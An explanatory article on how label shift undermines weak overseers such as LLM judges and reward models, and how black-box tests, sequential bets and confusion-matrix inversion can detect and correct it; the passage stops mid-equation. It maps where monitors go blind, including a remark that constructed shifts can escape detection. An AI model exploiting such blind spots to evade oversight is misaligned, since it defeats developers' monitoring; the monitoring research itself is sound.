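# Detecting and correcting a change in the mix of situations a weak overseer judges

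## An overseer calibrated on one mix of situations and used on another

A weak overseer is a person or model whose verdicts are used to train, evaluate or monitor a more capable model. It may be a human rater, a reward model (a network that scores answers roughly as human raters would), or a language model prompted to act as a judge. To measure how often the overseer makes mistakes, a developer runs it on a reference set of examples with known correct verdicts. The developer then assumes that the same error rates apply to the live queries, the unlabelled cases the overseer judges afterwards. This assumption is reliable only if the live queries resemble the reference set. A common difference between them is label shift, in which the same kinds of case appear in different proportions. Statisticians have long had methods for estimating the new proportions from unlabelled data, some of them from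 epidemiology, where they are used to estimate how common a disease has become. Whether such methods can detect and measure a change in the mix of queries, and correct the oversight for it, depends on what has changed and what has stayed the same.

An overseer can become weak simply because the model under it improves. Ansh, writing on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two responses. Developers can strengthen the overseer, for instance by making the model argue against a copy of itself, or they can keep the overseer as it is and try to make the stronger model generalise well from imperfect labels. The second approach is weak-to-strong training, and Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave it its standard experimental form. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, let it label held-out examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels.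 For comparison they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (ceiling performance − weak performance)

The share of the gap recovered is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if the weak labels did no harm. With a GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4 as the student, the student typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% with an extra loss term that reinforced its confidence in its own predictions. On the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models, the figure was roughly 10%. The teacher learned from and then labelled examples of the same task, so the mix of situations did not change. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), discussed in a later section, examines what happens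 when group shares differ between the two sets of examples.

### Why an average accuracy belongs to a mix

Each query belongs to one of a fixed list of kinds, called situations, and the mix is the share of queries in each situation. An overseer's average accuracy is its accuracy in each situation, weighted by that situation's share. If the mix changes, the average can change even though the overseer is as accurate in each situation as before.

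Published averages can hide how much a judge's accuracy depends on the mix of cases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models judge 600 question-answer pairs with access to the verified answers. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but it was about 64% on the 47 pairs where fewer than 90% of the judge designs agreed, which implies roughly 99% on the rest. If such pairs had made up half of the test instead of 8%, the same judges would have averaged around 82%. Some of the low score on those pairs comes from how they were selected, since judges who disagree on a yes-or-no question cannot all be right.

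Splitting runs by length is cleaner, because length does not depend on the judges. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, studied models that judge computer-using agents, which are AI systems that operate browsers, phones and desktops. When runs went past 16 steps, the judges' accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57, and the share of failed runs they accepted as successes rose from 0.20 to 0.37. Failed runs were also markedly longer than successful ones, so long runs fail more often as well as being harder to judge. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, saw a similar pattern when evaluators picked the better of two tool-using runs. Accuracy was fairly steady on short runs but dropped sharply above 32,000 tokens, where several evaluators did worse than chance.

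The tasks people give models also change quickly. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent Claude Code from October 2025 to April 2026, and estimated the value of each task by comparing it with freelance job postings. The value of the typical task rose by about 25% over that period, so an overseer calibrated in October would have been judging rather different work by April. The rise is awkward for the methods discussed here because it appeared within almost every kind of work, which a change in the proportions between kinds of work cannot explain.

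### A running example

Suppose the overseer judges only two situations, routine questions and long agent tasks. For each query it either passes the answer or flags it as wrong. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Routine | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the reference set | 80% | 20% |
| Share of live queries | 40% | 60% |
| Answers that are wrong | 10% | 50% |
| Wrong answers the overseer catches | 95% | 50% |
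| Right answers the overseer passes | 95% | 90% |
| Overseer's accuracy | 95% | 70% |
| Queries the situation classifier labels "long" | 10% | 80% |
| Shift weight | 0.5 | 3 |

Accuracy on long tasks is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. Overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90 on the reference mix and 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.80 on the live mix, even though the overseer has not changed.

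The fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% understates the damage, because nearly all the new errors are wrong answers that the overseer passes, which are the dangerous kind. These rise from 5.4% of all queries to 15.2%, while false alarms barely move, from 4.6% to 4.8%. About one in fifteen of the answers passed on the reference mix was wrong, compared with one in five on the live mix. Anyone who trains a stronger model on the passed answers is now using much less accurate data, and the error rates measured on the reference mix don't show this.

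The shift weight in the last row is the live share of a situation divided by its reference share. Write z for the situation, p for the reference distribution and q for the live one:

w(z) = q(z) / p(z)

Routine questions get a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and long tasks get a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes the general method, which is to average over the available distribution after multiplying each term by the ratio of the target distribution to the available one. The result is the average under the target distribution. In this example, the live accuracy is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.70 = 0.80, calculated from reference labels and the two weights without any live labels.

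The weights contain q(z), the live mix, which nobody has observed. If a log records the situation, for example by storing the number of steps, counting is enough to find q(z). The example assumes the harder case, where a person or a model has to read a query to tell which situation it belongs to. Here a situation classifier, a separate model from the overseer, does this imperfectly. It labels 80% of the long tasks as "long", but also 10% of the routine questions. It therefore labels 24% of the reference set and 52% of the live queries as "long". The true live share is 60%, and the estimators in later sections are different ways to estimate that share from outputs like the 52%.

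### Label shift, covariate shift and concept shift

The formal definitions start from the two ways of factorising a joint distribution. Let x be a query together with the answer under judgement, and let c be its class, whatever the classes happen to be. Then

p(x, c) = p(c) p(x|c) = p(x) p(c|x).

Under label shift, also called target shift or prior probability shift, the class shares p(c) change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so the live distribution is q(x, c) = q(c) p(x|c). Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but the class probabilities for any given input stay the same, so q(x, c) = q(x) p(c|x).

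*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates the difference between label shift and covariate shift with pneumonia. A clinic trains a predictor on patients of whom 0.1% have the disease. In January, it predicts that 5% of patients have it. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray but is more common, which is label shift. Treating the change as covariate shift would be a mistake. If cough were the only input, that would mean assuming that the probability of pneumonia given a cough stays constant, but that probability rises in an epidemic.

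In the textbook sense, concept shift is a change in p(c|x) while the inputs stay the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2025) gives the example of sorting newspaper articles into local and world news, where the right answer depends on the newspaper's location. Oversight needs a broader definition that covers any change inside a situation. In the running example, long tasks might start to involve unfamiliar software, the developer might tighten the standard for a correct answer, or the overseer might catch only 30% of the wrong answers on long tasks instead of 50%. The shares of routine and long queries don't have to change in any of these cases.

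Some assumption of this kind about what stays fixed is needed to learn anything about performance from unlabelled queries. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) explain why in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*. If the live inputs have exactly the same distribution as the reference inputs, any method that uses only inputs must report no change, even though the correct labels of those inputs could have become anything.

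Label shift is easier to correct for here than covariate shift. Correcting for covariate shift generally requires estimating the ratio q(x)/p(x) over all possible queries and answers, which is hard when the text runs to thousands of tokens. Under label shift, the ratio depends only on the class, so there is one unknown per class. The example has two classes, and because their live shares add up to one, only one share has to be estimated.

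### Three things that can play the part of the label

The label is obvious in the pneumonia case, but with an overseer it could be any of three things: the situation z, the correct verdict y (whether the answer is right or wrong), or the pair (z, y). *Change is Hard* (2023) makes a related distinction for classifiers in general, between shifts in an attribute of the data and shifts in the class the model has to predict. Each choice of label requires a different assumption about what stays fixed.

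Taking z as the label assumes that p(x|z) stays fixed, meaning that long tasks today look like the long tasks in the reference set. Because x includes the answer, the share of wrong answers within each situation must also stay fixed if the standard for correctness does. The running example meets this condition by construction, since long tasks go wrong 50% of the time both before and after the mix changes.

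Taking y as the label assumes that p(x|y) stays fixed, meaning that right answers as a group keep looking the same, and so do wrong ones. This assumption fails in the example. Long tasks account for 56% of the wrong answers in the reference set but 88% of those among live queries. The overseer is poor at catching wrong answers on long tasks, so its overall catch rate falls from 70% to 55%, although its catch rate within each situation has not changed. A developer might still reweight by verdict alone, because the overseer is already a classifier for y and developers usually know its catch rate and pass rate. Even if the developer knew the true live share of wrong answers, which is 34% against 18% in the reference set, the predicted accuracy would be 86%. The actual accuracy is 80%, so the prediction would miss more than half of the drop from the reference set.

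The pair (z, y) requires the weakest assumption of the three, which is only that p(x|z, y) stays fixed. Wrong answers to long tasks must look the same as before, as must the other three combinations. Chen and colleagues study a general version called sparse joint shift, in which the labels and a few features shift together while the distribution of the remaining features, given those, stays the same. Their example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a company, where the rate of leaving goes up in some states and down in others. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) notes that such a shift can alter both p(y|x) and p(x|y), so neither label shift nor covariate shift in y describes it.

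Using weights on the pair instead of on z alone matters when the stronger model improves. Suppose the share of wrong answers on long tasks falls from 50% to 30%, while the overseer still catches 50% of wrong answers and passes 90% of right ones. Its accuracy on long tasks becomes 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78, and its overall live accuracy is about 85%. The estimate would still be 80% with weights on z alone, but weights on the pair can account for the change.

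They are harder to estimate, though, because there are now four classes to tell apart instead of two. Chen and colleagues prove that unlabelled data determine the answer if the features that did not shift have linearly independent distributions across the classes, which roughly means that they look different enough from class to class. The situation classifier separates routine tasks from long ones. Within the long tasks, separating right answers from wrong ones falls by default to the overseer, which flags half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. Its flags are usable but noisy, and they are noisiest on long tasks, where the correction matters most. Chen and colleagues also assume that the shifted features are observed, whereas here a classifier has to guess the situation.

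### Stable error rates, and no new situations

Repairing the oversight requires both a correct estimate of the live mix and per-situation rates in the table that still hold on live queries. If v is the overseer's verdict, p(v|y, z) must stay fixed. For a frozen model that sees only x, this follows from the assumption about p(x|z, y), because the verdict depends on the class only through x. Lipton and colleagues use the same step to derive their estimator. The assumption does not guarantee that p(v|y, z) stays fixed for a human rater who gets tired or learns on the job, or for a judge whose prompt has been rewritten.

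Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that detailed prompts barely changed accuracy in their classification task but reduced leniency, the share of a judge's errors that consist of passing a wrong answer, by 28.9 percentage points. Changing the judge's underlying model shifted leniency by up to 56.1 points. Any correction uses the overseer's catch rate and pass rate as separate inputs, so two judges with the same accuracy can need quite different corrections.

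The judge's error rates can also change when the stronger model changes, even if the judge stays the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens when a judge is calibrated once and the calibration is reused for every model under comparison. If the judge's error rates differ between those models, the corrected comparison can be severely biased, and in a case study on the question set MMLU-Pro it ranked the models in the wrong order. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise shows that existing corrections can go wrong when the calibration and test sets differ in distribution.

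The support condition must also hold: every situation that occurs among the live queries must occur in the reference set, so p(z) > 0 wherever q(z) > 0. Otherwise the weight q(z)/p(z) divides by zero. In practice, nobody has measured the overseer's error rates in a situation missing from the reference set, and the situation classifier has no class for it, so it will assign the new queries to whichever existing class they most resemble. If the label is the pair (z, y), the condition applies to each combination, so a reference set with long tasks but no wrong answers to them would not satisfy it.

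Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, give a real example of a situation missing from a judge's training data. They took an existing judge, fine-tuned on web-browsing runs, and tested it on 931 runs of agents operating Android phones. It scored 76.3%, below all 30 of the other judges in their main comparison. Reweighting its training data could not have helped, because the data contained no phone runs. This evidence is only suggestive. The next-lowest judge scored 76.4%, and this judge has only 7 billion parameters, so its size may explain its low score as much as its training data does.

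### Do situations cause queries?

As a rule of thumb, label shift is a reasonable assumption when the class causes the input. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, illustrate this with handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention produces the image. How people form a 7 doesn't depend on how many 7s they write, so p(x|c) should stay the same when p(c) changes. If the input causes the class, p(c|x) should stay the same instead, and covariate shift is the better assumption. Damke and Hüllermeier call the difference between the two assumptions subtle and say that it mostly comes down to which causal direction one assumes.

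Situations seem to fit the digit pattern reasonably well, since a user's long task gives rise to the query. Correct verdicts fit it badly, because an answer's content determines whether it is wrong, so the arrow runs from x to y. This is another reason to be wary of using y as the label.

However, the assumption that p(x|z) stays fixed fits less well here than it does with digits. Someone has to define the situations, and may well do so with a rule about the query itself, such as "more than 16 steps". Such a rule doesn't guarantee that the mix of queries within a class stays the same. If runs drifted from 20 steps to 80, they would all still be in the "long" class, but p(x|z) would have changed completely.

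The mix of situations and the contents of each situation can also change together, and this difficulty is harder to remove by redefining terms. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism and the distribution of causes are independent, so that a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. They also mention work on cases where this assumption fails, including one in which two data sets reflect different values of a common cause. A new release of the stronger model seems to be such a common cause. Users send it longer tasks because it has become better at them, and its answers to those tasks, including the wrong ones, no longer look like the old model's. Even with a perfect estimate of the new mix, the developer would then be multiplying it by error rates measured on the previous model.

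## Testing whether the mix has changed

Before estimating a new mix, a developer can check whether the mix has changed. Lipton and colleagues propose a simple check, black-box shift detection. The developer runs the situation classifier on the reference queries and on the live queries, then compares the two sets of outputs with a two-sample test, which checks statistically whether two samples come from the same distribution. The developer doesn't have to label any live queries. The check also avoids comparing the queries themselves, which would be hard because two-sample tests lose power quickly when each observation has thousands of dimensions, as a long text does.

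### Why the outputs are enough

Let ẑ be the classifier's output for a query, and let C be the confusion matrix with entries p(ẑ|z). Under label shift, q(ẑ|z) = p(ẑ|z), because the output depends only on the query. Adding up over situations gives

p(ẑ) = Σ p(ẑ|z) p(z) and q(ẑ) = Σ p(ẑ|z) q(z).

Subtracting one from the other, with the shares written as vectors, gives

q(ẑ) − p(ẑ) = C [q(z) − p(z)].

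If the mixes are equal, the right-hand side is zero, so the outputs have the same distribution. Conversely, if the outputs have the same distribution, C times the difference between the mixes is zero. Because C is invertible, that difference must be zero, so the mixes are equal.

In the running example, each percentage point added to the true share of long tasks adds 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 points to the share labelled "long". The rise from 20% to 60% therefore moves the labelled share from 24% to 52%. If the classifier labelled both kinds of query "long" equally often, this difference would be zero, C would not be invertible, and a change in the mix would not affect the labelled share.

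Lipton and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. They split the images at random into training, validation and test sets of 20,000 each, and removed some of the 5s from the training and validation sets. They trained a small neural network and compared its outputs on the validation and test sets using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. When they removed no 5s, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a test at the 5% level would give a false alarm 5% of the time. When they removed half of the 5s, the test had more power than a kernel two-sample test on the raw images, and nearly as much as an ideal test that used the true digits. Training the network for longer increased the power further.

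### How many queries a test needs

Suppose the developer knows the reference share labelled "long", p₀ = 24%, exactly. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of live queries that gives an 80% chance of detecting a live share p₁ is roughly

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

| True live share of long tasks | Share labelled "long" | Overseer's accuracy | Queries needed | Queries needed with a perfect classifier |
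|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27.5% | 88.8% | 1,200 | 530 |
| 30% | 31% | 87.5% | 310 | 140 |
| 40% | 38% | 85% | 80 | 36 |
| 60% | 52% | 80% | 20 | 9 |

The smallest numbers are rough because the formula uses a normal approximation. Halving the size of the change roughly quadruples the number of queries needed. The change that takes 1,200 queries to detect lowers the overseer's accuracy by only about one point, so a developer might reasonably accept finding it late.

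Detecting a rise in long tasks from 20% to 60% of queries would take about 290 queries using the overseer's overall flag rate, instead of 20 using the situation classifier. The overseer flags 14% of routine answers and 30% of long ones, so this rise increases its overall flag rate only from 17.2% to 23.6%.

The developer has to estimate the reference share from a limited number of examples, so treating it as known is optimistic. If the reference and live samples are the same size, detecting the rise to 25% takes about 2,450 queries in each. More live queries can't fully make up for a small reference set, because they add no information about the reference distribution. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, prove that a fixed reference size limits the power of any test that controls false alarms for every possible distribution,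 however long the monitoring lasts. With 1,000 reference examples, the two-sided test here would detect the rise to 25% only about 70% of the time, even with unlimited live queries.

Shift tests usually work better when they use the classifier's probabilities instead of its final labels. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared shift detectors on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Across all the shifts they simulated, the best method ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each class probability, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. With 1,000 test images it detected 70% of the shifts, compared with 46% for a test on the predicted labels. But it did much worse when the only change was removing images from one class, detecting 40% of those shifts with 1,000 images and 70% with 10,000. Those figures average over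 removing 10%, 50% or all of the class, so some of the changes were very small.

### What an alarm does not show

The proof assumes label shift, and an alarm doesn't confirm that assumption, because any change in the inputs can alter the classifier's outputs. Suppose the mix stays at 80% routine and 20% long, but users start writing wordier routine questions, and the classifier now labels 45% of them "long" instead of 10%. The share labelled "long" becomes 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 52%, the same as if long tasks had risen to 60% of the mix. A later section covers how to tell these cases apart.

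Other changes can also be easier to detect than a change in the mix. In the experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, the detector that found 40% of the thinned-out classes with 1,000 images found 90% of moderate rotations, shifts and zooms. They considered it good news that the method works on so many kinds of change, and this is useful in a general warning system. It also means that an alarm is weak evidence that reweighting by situation is the right response.

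An alarm doesn't mean that anything has got worse, either. If long tasks fell from 20% to 5% of queries, the test would eventually detect the change, even though the overseer's accuracy would rise to nearly 94%. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically clear difference between MNIST's training and test sets, partly because the 6s lean slightly differently, and judged it harmless. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) give an example where one class falls from 70% to 30% of cases, but the old classifier still works because the classes are so well separated.

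Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore prefer to test the error rate directly. Their method raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the live error rate exceeds an upper bound on the reference error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) develop the same idea for streams that keep changing. But Podkopaev and Ramdas's method requires someone to supply correct verdicts for some live queries. In the running example, a simple fixed-size test would need about 85 of these verdicts to detect the overseer's fall from 90% to 80% accuracy, whereas detecting the change in the mix that caused it would take about 20 unlabelled queries. However, the labelled test would also detect a fall in accuracy with any other cause.

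### What silence does not show

A test can miss a change because it had too few queries or because two changes cancel out. If long tasks rise to 30% of queries while the classifier's rate of recognising them drops from 80% to 57%, the share labelled "long" stays at 24%, and no number of queries will reveal the change from those labels. A new situation missing from the reference set could also go unnoticed if the classifier happened to label 24% of its queries "long".

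The classifier cannot detect some changes, such as a stricter standard for correct answers or a fall in the overseer's catch rate. If the catch rate dropped from 50% to 30% on long tasks, accuracy on the reference mix would fall from 90% to 88% without any change in the queries.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that someone can easily construct shifts that disappear when a test reduces each input to a few numbers. They think such shifts are very unlikely to arise by accident, and they don't offer their method as a defence against an adversary. This caveat matters more here because the model under oversight writes part of every input.

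### Testing again and again

Live queries keep arriving, so a developer will want to test more than once. If a developer runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on fresh queries every week, the chance of a false alarm within a year is 93% even if the mix never changes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) calls this a trap, because any fixed-sample test repeated on an endless stream will eventually raise a false alarm. Dividing the 5% among 52 weekly tests keeps the chance of a false alarm within the year to at most 5%, but detecting a rise to 25% would then take about 2,600 queries a week instead of 1,200. If the tests reuse earlier queries, this division is stricter than necessary, because overlapping tests tend to give the same result.

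*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes a way to test continuously by betting. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and places bets that would be fair if nothing had changed. In the running example, one such bet multiplies the wealth by 0.52/0.24 ≈ 2.17 whenever the classifier labels a query "long", and by 0.48/0.76 ≈ 0.63 otherwise. The average multiplier on the reference mix is exactly 1. By Ville's inequality, if the mix hasn't changed, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a developer can check after every query and raise the alarm at 20. If long tasks make up 60% of queries from the start, the alarm comes after about 17 queries on average.

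This simple bet is slow to detect a late change because it tends to lose money before the mix changes. After 1,000 queries on the old mix, it would need about 900 on the new one to reach 20. Liu and colleagues split the initial wealth among bets that start at different times, so some of it remains when the change comes. The detection delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change, and they prove that no method with the same guarantee can avoid this growth. In one of their image experiments, where corrupted photographs followed 8,000 clean ones, their method took 51 images to detect the change and an earlier betting method took 245.

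A developer who can tolerate an occasional false alarm can instead control the average time between them. The classic procedure, CUSUM, resets the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so a long quiet period does no damage. Evans and G'Sell (2020), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, adapt it to label shift by using the classifier's probabilities. If a(x) is the calibrated probability that query x is a long task, the multiplier for the running example is

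λ(x) = 0.5 (1 − a(x)) + 3 a(x),

which is an average of the two shift weights. In their simulations, one class rose from 40% to 70% of cases. With about 500 observations between false alarms, the detector took about 29 observations to notice. They also simulated an outbreak of dengue fever using real patient records, and probabilities again worked better than yes-or-no predictions. The formula needs a guess at the new share, but averaging over a range of plausible shares worked about as well as knowing the right one.

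The speed of detection depends on label shift holding. When Evans and G'Sell also changed what the cases in each class looked like, the delay rose from 29 observations to between 70 and 541 in the simplest version of the simulation. At 541, the detector took longer to flag a real change than to raise a false alarm. A detector that knew the true distributions needed fewer than 30 observations in every case.

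These calculations also assume that queries arrive independently, but in real traffic they rarely do. If one user sends ten nearly identical tasks in a row, they carry little more information than one. The contents of each class can drift too. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), detectors with thresholds set on shuffled data had false-alarm rates of 68% to 99% on two real streams in their original order, mainly because of natural drift within the classes. Setting the thresholds on data in its original order removed the false alarms but left the detectors with almost no power to detect a deliberate corruption.

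### Choosing a window

Many monitors look only at a recent window of queries. Lipton and colleagues point out that a longer window gives a more precise estimate but a less current one. In the running example, a window of 20 queries detects a jump to 60% long tasks about four times in five, but it detects a rise to 25% hardly more often than it gives a false alarm. A window of 1,200 can detect the smaller rise once all its queries come from the new mix. But after a jump to 60%, it needs about 150 queries from the new mix to reach the same 80% chance of an alarm, because the old queries dilute the change. Running both windows is a natural compromise, provided the developer allows for the extra false alarms.

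The reference set should stay fixed while the window moves. Some monitors add each new query to the reference set. Kuang and Xia warn that after a change, this contaminates the comparison and makes later queries from the new mix look normal. The problem is worst when the change comes early.

### Following a mix that keeps moving

A yes-or-no test is of limited use when the mix keeps changing. In *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) instead estimate the class shares in every round and adjust the model each time. They make each estimate from a small unlabelled batch, using the confusion-matrix method described in the next section. The best step size for the adjustment depends on how fast the mix is changing, which nobody knows in advance, so they run several learners with different step sizes and combine them.

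They measure success by dynamic regret, the total extra loss compared with using the best model for each round. The older measure, static regret, compares the learner with a single fixed model, which is a low standard when the mix keeps changing. Their bound on expected dynamic regret is of order

V^(1/3) T^(2/3),

where T is the number of rounds and V is the total change in the class shares from round to round. The average per round is therefore of order (V/T)^(1/3). It shrinks towards zero if the mix settles down, but not if the mix keeps changing by a similar amount every round. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) offers another streaming estimator, whose cost per update doesn't grow with the number of queries.

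When the mix is usually stable, continual correction has a drawback because each new estimate adds noise. For occasional changes, Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting the model only after a test has detected a shift. A developer who already has particular weights in mind, such as 0.5 and 3, can also check them against new labelled cases before relying on them. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) does this with a bet that gains when the reweighted model predicts the labels better than the original. The developer must fix the weights before seeing those labels. Winning the bet supports using the correction over leaving the model alone, but it doesn't show that the weights are the right size. If the true weights were 0.5 and 3, a milder pair such as 0.7 and 2.2 might pass too.

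## Estimating the new mix by inverting a confusion matrix

Once a test has detected a change, the same classifier outputs are enough to estimate its size. In the running example, let s be the true live share of long tasks. The classifier labels 80% of long tasks and 10% of routine questions "long", so the share of live queries with that label is

0.80 s + 0.10 (1 − s) = 0.10 + 0.70 s.

The observed share is 52%, so

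s = (0.52 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.60.

Subtracting 0.10 removes the share that would get the label even if there were no long tasks. Dividing the remainder by 0.70 gives the estimated share of long tasks, because replacing a routine question with a long task makes the label only 70 percentage points more likely. Dividing each estimated share by its reference share gives the shift weights, 3 for long tasks and 0.5 for routine questions.

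With more than two situations, the same steps use the whole confusion matrix C. The live label shares equal C times the live mix, so the developer inverts C:

q̂(z) = C⁻¹ q̂(ẑ), and ŵ(z) = q̂(z) / p̂(z).

Lipton and colleagues call this black-box shift estimation, or BBSE, because it needs only the classifier's outputs. They also solve for the weights directly, using a matrix J whose entries are joint shares p(ẑ, z) of the reference set. In the example, J w = q(ẑ) is a pair of equations:

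0.72 w(routine) + 0.04 w(long) = 0.48

0.08 w(routine) + 0.16 w(long) = 0.52

The 0.04, for instance, means that 4% of reference queries are long tasks labeled "routine". The solution is again 0.5 and 3.

Counting the labels overstates the share of long tasks in the reference set and understates it among live queries, so no fixed correction could repair the count. The count is right only when the two kinds of mistake cancel, which happens here when long tasks make up exactly a third of queries. Counting also understates changes. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) gives an example in which the true shares are 14% in manifestos and 6% in news, but counting the classifier's labels gives 11.3% and 7.7%. The raw counts show less than half of the real difference, and the adjustment recovers all of it.

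Epidemiologists had this formula decades before machine learning researchers did. Damke and Hüllermeier trace the two-class version at least to Gart and Buck's 1966 work on screening tests, and *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) made the same adjustment to the frequency of positive tests. Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, addressed the problem for classifiers, and machine learning researchers now call the method adjusted count. Lipton and colleagues learned of these predecessors only after submitting their paper. Their paper added an error bound, the detection test described above, and a demonstration on high-dimensional inputs such as images. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still counts this approach as one of two state-of-the-art families, alongside maximum likelihood.

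### What the classifier does and does not have to get right

BBSE requires label shift, a reference set that covers every live situation, and an invertible confusion matrix C. C is invertible when no situation's pattern of labels is a weighted combination of the other situations' patterns.

The classifier doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose its two labels were swapped, so that it calls 10% of long tasks and 80% of routine questions "long". It would then label 38% of live queries "long", and the estimated share of long tasks would be (0.38 − 0.80) / (0.10 − 0.80) = 0.60. The matrix records the classifier's biases on the reference set, and inverting it removes them from the live counts. This works only if the biases stay the same, as they do under label shift.

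The classifier's probabilities don't need to be calibrated either. A developer can average them instead of counting labels, which gives a "soft" confusion matrix rather than a "hard" one. Suppose the average probability of "long" is 0.70 on long tasks and 0.15 on routine questions. The reference average is then 0.26, although only 20% of reference queries are long tasks, so the probabilities are miscalibrated. The live average is 0.48, and the estimated live share of long tasks is still (0.48 − 0.15) / (0.70 − 0.15) = 0.60.

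A soft confusion matrix can have an inverse when the hard one does not. If long tasks were so rare in training that the classifier never gave them a probability above one half, it would label everything "routine", and the hard matrix would have no inverse. The average probabilities could still differ between the two situations, in which case the soft matrix would have one. Damke and Hüllermeier say that soft outputs can carry more information than hard labels, but that whether they do depends on the problem and on the quality of the probabilities. Even with a soft matrix, the method reduces the live probabilities to one average per class. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, attribute BBSE's statistical inefficiency to information that the confusion matrix discards. The maximum-likelihood methods in the next section are meant to keep more of it.

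The developer should measure C on examples that the classifier did not train on. If C were measured on the training examples, and the classifier's rates there were 90% and 5% instead of 80% and 10%, the estimate would be 0.47 / 0.85, or 55% instead of 60%. Lipton and colleagues split the labelled data, training on one half and measuring C on the other. They suggest that using all the data for both may be a useful heuristic that adds only a small bias, but the bias could be considerable if a large network has nearly memorised its training set.

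### How a weak classifier magnifies noise

In theory any invertible matrix will do, but in practice a nearly singular one greatly amplifies sampling error. For example, a classifier that labels 50% of long tasks and 40% of routine questions "long" should label 46% of the live queries "long", which gives the same estimate as before, (0.46 − 0.40) / 0.10 = 0.60. But if chance raises that 46% to 49%, the estimate jumps to 90%. With the original classifier, the same three-point increase would raise the estimate only to 64%.

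The table assumes the developer knows C exactly, so all the noise comes from the live sample. The standard errors are in percentage points of the estimated live share of long tasks. The last column gives the number of live queries each classifier needs to match the original classifier's precision.

| Long tasks / routine questions labelled "long" | Smallest singular value of J | Standard error with 1,000 live queries | Live queries for a standard error of 2.3 |
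|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0.200 | 1.5 | 470 |
| 80% / 10% | 0.154 | 2.3 | 1,000 |
| 60% / 30% | 0.077 | 5.3 | 5,400 |
| 50% / 40% | 0.027 | 15.8 | 49,000 |

The weakest classifier needs about 49 times as many live queries as the original because its two rates differ by 10 points instead of 70, and the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of that difference.

The reference set also adds noise, because a set of 1,000 examples contains only 200 long tasks from which to estimate the 80%. Allowing for this raises the original classifier's standard error from 2.3 points to 3.4, so a 95% interval for the live share runs from about 53% to 67%. If the overseer's error rates in each situation are accurate, its live accuracy is then between about 78% and 82%, which is probably good enough to act on. For the weakest classifier, the standard error rises to roughly 27 points,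 and even that is optimistic because the 0.10 in the denominator now has a standard error of about 0.04.

A developer can often improve the estimate by moving the threshold at which the classifier outputs "long". *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) describes a rule that picks the threshold with the largest gap between the two rates. According to *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019), Forman proposed taking the median of the estimates from all thresholds where the gap exceeds 25 percentage points. For more than two situations, Lipton and colleagues suggest choosing the classifier whose confusion matrix has the largest minimum singular value. These choices require only reference labels, so a developer can make them before any live queries arrive.

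### Reading the error bound

Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the weights. With n labelled reference examples for estimating J, m live queries and k situations, it says that with high probability

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (A / σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m),

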